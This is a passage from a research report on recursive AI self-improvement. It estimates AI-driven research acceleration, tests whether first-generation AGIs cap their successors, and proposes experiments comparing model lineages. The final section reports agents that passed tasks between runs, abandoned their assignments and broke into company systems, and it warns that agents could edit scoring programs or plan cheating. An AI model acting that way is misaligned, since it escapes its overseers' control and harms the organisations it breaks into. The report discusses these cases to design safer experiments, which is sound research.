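1. AI progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If growth in compute stays the same, progress can double only if algorithms improve more than twice as fast. Suppose each accounts for half of the original pace of 1. To reach a pace of 2, algorithms have to contribute 1.5 instead of 0.5, which is three times as much. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
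2. Algorithms improve through researchers' work and through experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, it has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. The square of 2 is 4 and the square of 3 is 9, so researchers would have to get 4 to 9 times as much done.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need to be faster still, perhaps by a factor of 10.

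Her result is close to the 12 that employees reported. This agreement is some evidence for the figure, but a rough model and a casual poll could easily agree by chance. She accepts that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

The dispute over whether research labour can replace computing power also concerns the assumption in step 2. One of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggested that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, in which case more research labour alone could not double the pace. If METR is right that AI assistance caused most of the acceleration, that estimate is probably wrong, at least for Anthropic in 2026. But METR's public finding is about training compute. Anthropic might also have run more experiments, or AI might have helped it learn more from each one.

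### What the figures support

The evidence is strongest for the claim that AI speeds up human-led work. The index, the interviews and the volume of code all support this claim, and McCandlish agrees that the speedup is happening. Its size is much less certain, and nearly all the detailed evidence comes from one company.

There is some support for the claim that AI produces a better successor than humans would have built by the same date. If Anthropic's current pace is 1.9 and its pace without AI would be 1.18, people working alone would need about 19 months to make the progress it now makes in a year. On these figures, Anthropic's latest models are better than the ones it would otherwise have had by October 2026, but people working alone would have reached the same level about seven months later. None of the published figures shows that AI has produced a model or design that humans couldn't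 have produced given more time.

This leaves the same gap as Good's argument, because a better designer might only find the same designs sooner. A seven-month delay matters a great deal for safety, but it doesn't show that AI can find designs beyond human ability. Successive AI systems would need to find such designs to keep becoming more intelligent once people could no longer help.

Evidence that each successor is a better maker than the last is weaker still. Anthropic employees' self-reported productivity doubled when they moved from Mythos 5 to the newest internal model, which is consistent with the newer model being a better maker. But the employees also had more practice with AI by then, and they may have been running more agents. Researchers could separate these causes with a version of the swap test, giving two teams the same project and computing power but different generations of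 model. Anthropic may have run a similar test internally, but the public evidence doesn't include one.

Cotra's third step is a more indirect argument. Suppose each year's worth of progress at the old pace makes the next year's worth 20% harder, and Anthropic used to keep up by hiring. At twice the pace, research gets 44% harder in a year. Hiring still offsets only 20%, so AI has to become about 20% more helpful every year to keep the pace from falling. If Anthropic has maintained a doubled pace for a whole year, its models have probably become more useful to its researchers during that year.

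That inference is reasonable, but the data barely show whether the pace has been steady, has kept rising or peaked early. AI could also have become more helpful because Anthropic ran more copies of it, even if no single copy became a better researcher. And a model that has become a better assistant, for example by writing code twice as fast, may be no better at deciding what its successor should be like.

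Even if each AI system builds a better successor, progress might not keep accelerating, because the gains have to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham model both how AI may accelerate research and whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain the acceleration. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is evidence of how AI is accelerating research, but little evidence of whether the acceleration can sustain itself. Cotra's warning that the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds. METR's failure to find a bottleneck makes this a serious possibility, but doesn't show that it will happen.

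### Why a ceiling set by the first AGIs would not show yet

If the newest models outscore the earlier models that helped build them, that is evidence against the parent limit, but only for benchmark performance and only in lineages that had human help. It doesn't show what an isolated lineage could do. At Anthropic, people still direct the research, and each generation can use new data and more computing power. Human direction, data or computing power could each help a model exceed a limit that would have stopped its predecessors working alone, much as a few worked examples let the small Llama model catch up with Qwen.

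Outside inputs would also make a slowdown hard to interpret. If progress stalled, the cause could be a shortage of chips, a lack of good data or a weakness inherited from earlier models. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google wouldn't show whether the starting model caused the stall, because the companies also differ in their staff, data and chips.

One year of data could easily miss a ceiling. Suppose a lineage slows in proportion to how far it has come towards its ceiling. A lineage that is 5% of the way there grows only 5% more slowly than one with no ceiling, and METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is far too wide to detect that difference. Faster research could hide the slowdown even in a lineage halfway to its ceiling. If AI help made research four times as fast while the approaching ceiling halved the rate of progress, Anthropic would see the same doubling as it would with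 a twofold boost and no ceiling.

The index might also keep rising after a limit had begun to hold successors back, because it mostly measures performance on tasks with clear answers. Each successor could score higher than the last and still inherit the first generation's poor judgement about which research questions are worth asking.

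## Research that could test whether the first generation sets a limit

The clearest evidence of how founders affect their successors would come from lineages that differ only in their founder. Commercial laboratories can't supply this evidence, so researchers would have to start such lineages on purpose, and the first ones would have to be small. Published work already includes some of the necessary experiments and measures. Designs below without a named author are this report's suggestions.

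### Extending Alexander's theorem

The pooled knowledge of founders with separate origins limits their descendants, but it is unclear how close the descendants can get to that limit. In the earlier example, founder A knew a doubling method, founder B knew the program for ω, and their pooled knowledge scored ω². A child that doubles once scores ω·3, twice ω·5, and ten times ω·1,025, so descendants can pass any score below ω². Founders that hide code from each other might fall well short of the limit.

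A mathematician could fix what the founders know, vary who trusts whom and who knows whose code, and work out the smallest ordinal above every score their descendants can reach. If that ordinal always equals the pool's score, only the founders' knowledge sets the ceiling. If it changes with these relationships, the way the founders work together also helps set the ceiling. The founder limit is false in either case, because the example is already a counterexample.

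A second extension would cover a parent that thinks its child is probably truthful. Alexander lets the parent choose its child's design at random, but only if it knows that every possible design would be truthful. Replacing certainty with high probability may not remove the limit. Say that a system accepts a program if it gives the program at least a 99% chance of being an ordinal notation, and score systems by the programs they accept. The argument would then go like this:

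1. Suppose that parent and child accept only programs that really are notations. The parent knows the child's code and is at least 99% sure that the child accepts only notations.
2. The parent writes a program P that prints everything the child accepts.
3. If the child has made no mistakes, P is a notation. The parent is therefore at least 99% sure that P is a notation, and accepts it.
4. P names the child's score, so the parent's score is higher.

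This is only a sketch, but it suggests that the limit would fail if a parent believed that nearly all of its child's claims were true without believing that all of them were. If each of 1,000 claims independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 37%, and one false claim is enough to stop P from being a notation.

A full theory would need a score for systems that are sometimes wrong. Mathematicians could then vary the share of errors that parents tolerate, keep everything else about the systems the same, and ask whether an endless lineage exists. If Alexander's limit is robust, lineages will still have to end when parents tolerate a few errors, whereas any tolerance will allow an endless lineage if the limit depends on perfect truthfulness.

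The third extension would let makers learn from an environment. Mathematicians could start with one founder, add different kinds of true information, and calculate how much each kind raises the highest score the founder's descendants can reach. Records of what programs printed should not raise it, because a founder with unlimited time could have run the same programs. A lineage with a laboratory might therefore have the same ceiling on this measure as an isolated one, while becoming far better at medicine. A trusted mathematician's claim that some program is a notation could raise the score a lot. The hard case is a system that infers from a pattern in its observations that a program prints only notations, because that inference is only probably right.

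### Two experiments to build on

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an "ignition test" of whether an improved agent is better at driving further improvement than the agent that produced it. The researchers' system rewrites the code around a frozen model and keeps rewrites that score higher on hidden tests. They had an improved agent and the original human-built one each work on the same starting program, in three runs of 50 steps. The improved agent's final scores averaged 0.780 and the original's averaged 0.782. The improved agent got near its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the original, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to draw a conclusion.

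The test varies the improver but not the founder. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment that would be better for comparing founders. Systems in it can change their own weights as well as the surrounding code, and each accepted version carries out the next round of changes. One 27-billion-parameter model raised its score on factual questions from 82% to 85% and then 88%.

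Qu and colleagues also had two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the same starting system, and neither consistently improved it more than the system improved itself. But the stronger models stopped early. Every run had 30 hours available, and in the runs without benchmark feedback, Sol used just over one hour, Astra four to seven, and the self-improving system 25 to 29. To compare founders fairly, researchers therefore have to record how much time and computing power each lineage uses. All these runs began with the same model, so the next step would be to vary the starting model.

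### A comparison of founders

Suppose researchers take four versions of one language model from different points in its original training. The versions have the same size and design, so they cost the same to run, but they score 20, 30, 40 and 50 out of 100 on a hidden set of programming and mathematics problems. Each becomes the founder of ten separate lineages. A round goes as follows:

1. The current system proposes a change to its weights, its training data or the code around it, and builds a child.
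2. A program that the lineage can't edit scores the child.
3. The best system so far builds the next child, and earlier versions stay in an archive.

Every lineage gets the same number of chip-hours per round to split between running the maker and training the child. All lineages use the same library of training data and the same checks, and get no help from people or other models. A run ends after 50 rounds without a gain.

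Researchers would record the highest hidden score and the number of rounds needed to reach it. They should also test the final systems' ability to design AI. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) gives agents ten research projects, each with a training algorithm to improve. For each project, agents have four hours to write code and twelve hours to run it, and their work is scored by an evaluation they never see. The existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1.0. The best of six systems scored 0.250, so lineages would have plenty of room to improve before reaching the maximum score.

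The table shows made-up average final scores for four possible outcomes.

| Founder's score | Founder limit holds | Each founder sets a higher ceiling | Common ceiling | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 34 | 80 | 21 |
| 30 | 29 | 47 | 81 | 32 |
| 40 | 37 | 62 | 79 | 80 |
| 50 | 48 | 76 | 81 | 79 |

If the limits come from the world, the results should look like the "common ceiling" column, with the weakest founder's lineages taking perhaps 90 rounds to reach the ceiling and the strongest founder's only 25. If makers need a critical level of ability, lineages whose founders start below that level should barely improve, while those whose founders start above it should all reach about the same level.

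The ten reruns are necessary because results vary a lot by chance. Three complete runs of Srikanth and colleagues' system under the same protocol accepted seven, four and two rewrites. If final scores from one founder typically vary by about 6 points, an average over ten runs is accurate to about 2 points. That would be precise enough to detect gaps of 13 to 15 points between founders, but not gaps of 1 or 2.

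Averages could still hide a threshold. If researchers added a founder that scored 35 and its lineages averaged 55, all of them might have ended near 55, which would suggest a gradual effect. But if half ended near 30 and half near 80, that would suggest a threshold that some runs cross by luck. Researchers should publish the results of every run and test more founders in any range of starting scores where the results change sharply.

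If different founders lead to different ceilings, a follow-up study could look for the cause by taking a lineage stuck at 34 and replacing its inherited parts, one at a time, with the same parts from the strongest lineage. If new code raises it to 36 but new standards for judging its own work raise it to 70, the standards were the main obstacle. Researchers could also give every lineage ten times as much computing power. If they all then reach 80, the earlier differences came from how efficiently each lineage used scarce chips.

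*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* proposes a threshold that depends on a system's access to its own workings rather than on its score. To test this with a similar comparison, researchers could give two copies of a first-generation AGI the same tasks but let only one read its own code and training records. If the proposal is right, only that copy's lineage would keep improving.

### Cutting off outside data

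The next experiment would repeat the comparison with four groups of lineages. The first group would keep its automatic checks and receive new human-written text and problems every round. The second would have only the checks, the third only the new text and problems, and the fourth neither. Founders and computing power would be the same across groups.

According to Chen and colleagues, part of the sceptical case about recursive self-improvement is that training without an outside signal makes systems worse. If so, the fourth group should decline. The second group is the best test of an isolated lineage, because a founder could pass on a checking program.

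Suppose the weakest founder's descendants reach 80 in the first group, which receives new data, but stop at 34 in the second, which is isolated. The founder then limits only an isolated lineage. If they stop at 34 in both groups, new data isn't enough, and the founder may have passed on a poor way of learning. Researchers should also test very small amounts of outside help, since as few as sixty worked solutions have helped small models past a limit.

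### One founder or several

To test the value of separate origins, researchers could divide the same total computing power in four ways:

- One founder gets all of it.
- Four copies of that founder share it.
- Four different systems built by that founder share it.
- Four founders that people trained separately, on different data, share it.

Each group could pool its discoveries and build successors together, and the groups would be compared mainly by their best descendant's score on tasks that combine several fields. If pooled knowledge sets the limit, the separately trained founders should produce the highest-scoring descendant. If only the number of founders matters, the three groups of four should do equally well. If all lineages share the same limit, all four arrangements should reach the same final score.

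The comparison with a single founder is important because working together takes extra computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites an estimate by Ord that four agents needed about twice as many tokens (pieces of text) in total as one agent to reach the same score on a security benchmark, and that sixteen agents needed about double that. A group could therefore do worse than a single founder simply because it used its token budget on coordination.

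These results would show whether the benefit of separate origins extends to practical abilities. They would provide little evidence about Alexander's theorem itself, because task scores don't measure knowledge of ordinals.

### Counting the work behind each improvement

Final scores take a long time to obtain. In October 2026, Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed a measure that needs only two generations. There is positive recursive gain when a system has helped to build a successor that is better at making the next improvement. The successor either needs less work than its producer would for an improvement of similar size, or can make a bigger one with the same work and information.

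For example, suppose a system spends 100 chip-hours building a successor that makes 10% fewer errors. If the successor needs only 80 chip-hours to cut errors by another 10%, there is recursive gain. If it needs 130, each generation is still improving, but each improvement takes more computation. There is also recursive gain if the successor can cut errors by 15% with 100 chip-hours and the first system couldn't.

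Sunehag measures each improvement relative to the system that made it. With a fixed target, a successor could look like a better improver just because it started closer to the target. To confirm that a system helped produce its successor, researchers would change part of the system and see whether that changes how it produces the successor. He calls the process recursive self-improvement only if the gains continue over successive generations, judged by the same evaluator and the same rules for counting work.

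The number of steps needed for an improvement of a fixed size can't keep falling forever. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps and every later one takes at least one, the number can fall at most 999 times in a row. After that, recursive gain requires larger improvements or more information. But a lineage that takes the same number of steps for every improvement can keep getting more intelligent without recursive gain. The measure can therefore show whether a lineage is getting better at making improvements, but not how intelligent it can become.

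Researchers could run a faster test of founders by taking a descendant of a weak founder and a descendant of a strong one, both scoring 60, and measuring how much work each needs to cut its errors by another 10% with the same data and checks. The simple growth equation predicts equal amounts because it doesn't include ancestry. If one needs 400 chip-hours and the other 100, the founder has affected more than how soon its descendants reached 60. The difference might fade in later generations, so it wouldn't prove that the ceilings differ.

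At a commercial laboratory, people do part of the work. Sunehag counts human and machine work separately because one can fall while the other rises. If the next improvement takes 200 researcher-hours instead of 1,000 but ten times as much computation, progress may speed up even though the machines have become less efficient at making improvements.

### Figures that laboratories could report

Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for later reinforcement learning on checkable problems. He distinguishes generation time from doubling time. A laboratory that doubles a model's capability every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months, but it produces twice as many generations.

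Ord wants to know how long each AI generation takes because that affects how explosive growth can become. Knowing this would also help researchers judge whether a plateau reflects a ceiling. Six months without progress is weak evidence of a ceiling if one generation takes six months, but much stronger evidence if thirteen generations have failed to improve in that time. Laboratories would also need to report which models helped build which, or nobody could reconstruct the lineages.

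*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes a wish list of quantities that companies could measure and share. Its rough calculation from existing data suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. Burtsev wants to measure how much improvements in AI speed up later research, how much of each gain survives into the next system, and how much organizations learn from each other. The last measurement would show how isolated a laboratory's lineage is.

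### When a plateau is not a ceiling

A lineage's scores may stop rising because the test has no harder questions. One remedy is to measure cost as well as accuracy. Burtsev defines capability by the resources needed to complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. If the cost falls from $100 to $10 and then to $1, he counts two equal gains, even if every system gets every answer right.

Restrictive tests can also hide progress. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) warns that tight constraints can reduce AI development to tuning an existing system's settings, so agents never look for more important improvements. It recommends open-ended tasks on realistic hardware, with checks that solutions work and that agents haven't cheated. A single narrow test can also overstate progress. Qu and colleagues' system gained 6 points on factual questions, but its score on difficult science questions fell from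 65.2% to 53.0%. Poor research judgement, which might be the most important thing a founder passes on, is still hard to test. Chen and colleagues report a first mathematical account of what makes a research task promising, but a benchmark would have to come later.

Stopping a run too early is another danger. Srikanth and colleagues' longest series of improvements came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. A rule that ended the run after 20 steps without a gain would have stopped it at step 26 and missed the last five improvements. Even a long run can't reveal a distant ceiling. In the earlier example where each gain was 99% of the last, after ten generations the lineage was only about 4% behind one with no ceiling.

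Longer runs would take more time. With three-hour rounds like those Qu and colleagues used, 40 lineages of 100 rounds each would take 500 days if they ran one after another. Researchers would also have to retest promising children before accepting them, because a child that scored well by luck would become the starting point for every later generation in its lineage.

Results from small systems may also not apply to AGIs. Repeating the comparison with larger models could help show whether founders matter less as models grow, as they probably would if the gap between weak and strong founders' lineages shrank from 30 points to 15 and then 7. Even then, the trend might not extend to AGIs, which could be past a threshold that no small model comes near. Small experiments are better at refuting general claims than at predicting how AGIs will behave, since one isolated lineage that clearly passed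 its founder would disprove the founder limit for that measure.

### Which experiments are safe to run

The theoretical work carries little direct risk. Experiments with very small models on board games or artificial arithmetic also seem safe, because even a greatly improved model couldn't do much outside its task. Much of the comparison between founders could begin with these experiments. A fixed training program would do the work that the models can't, so the experiments would test inherited ability but not skill at design.

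Systems that rewrite the code around a weak frozen model are riskier, but the risk is manageable on a computer with no internet connection. The systems must not be able to edit the scoring program. In Srikanth and colleagues' run, the final agent added a patch that stopped one failed test case from crashing a whole evaluation. The repair was sensible, but another agent could use the same access to raise its own score. Qu and colleagues keep the evaluator, credentials and version records outside the part that agents can edit. Their setup includes network access, which an isolated lineage shouldn't have.

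Running lineages until they stop improving risks leading the systems to cheat. Sunehag discusses an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents used shared files to pass findings and tasks to later runs, abandoned their assignments and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. A lineage at its ceiling also has an impossible task, and each generation's notes to the next could include a plan for cheating. Researchers should therefore let a system report that it has found no improvement, as Qu and colleagues do. They should also read the notes before the next round starts. If collaborating founders hide code from each other, the researchers should still be able to see all of it.

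Models of around 30 billion parameters that retrain themselves need stricter limits, including a fixed supply of chips and human approval of each new generation. No small academic project should run the same experiment on a leading commercial model. A successful run could produce a system more dangerous than any its operators had tested, and a published account of how a series of models exceeded the limit set by its first generation would help others do the same.
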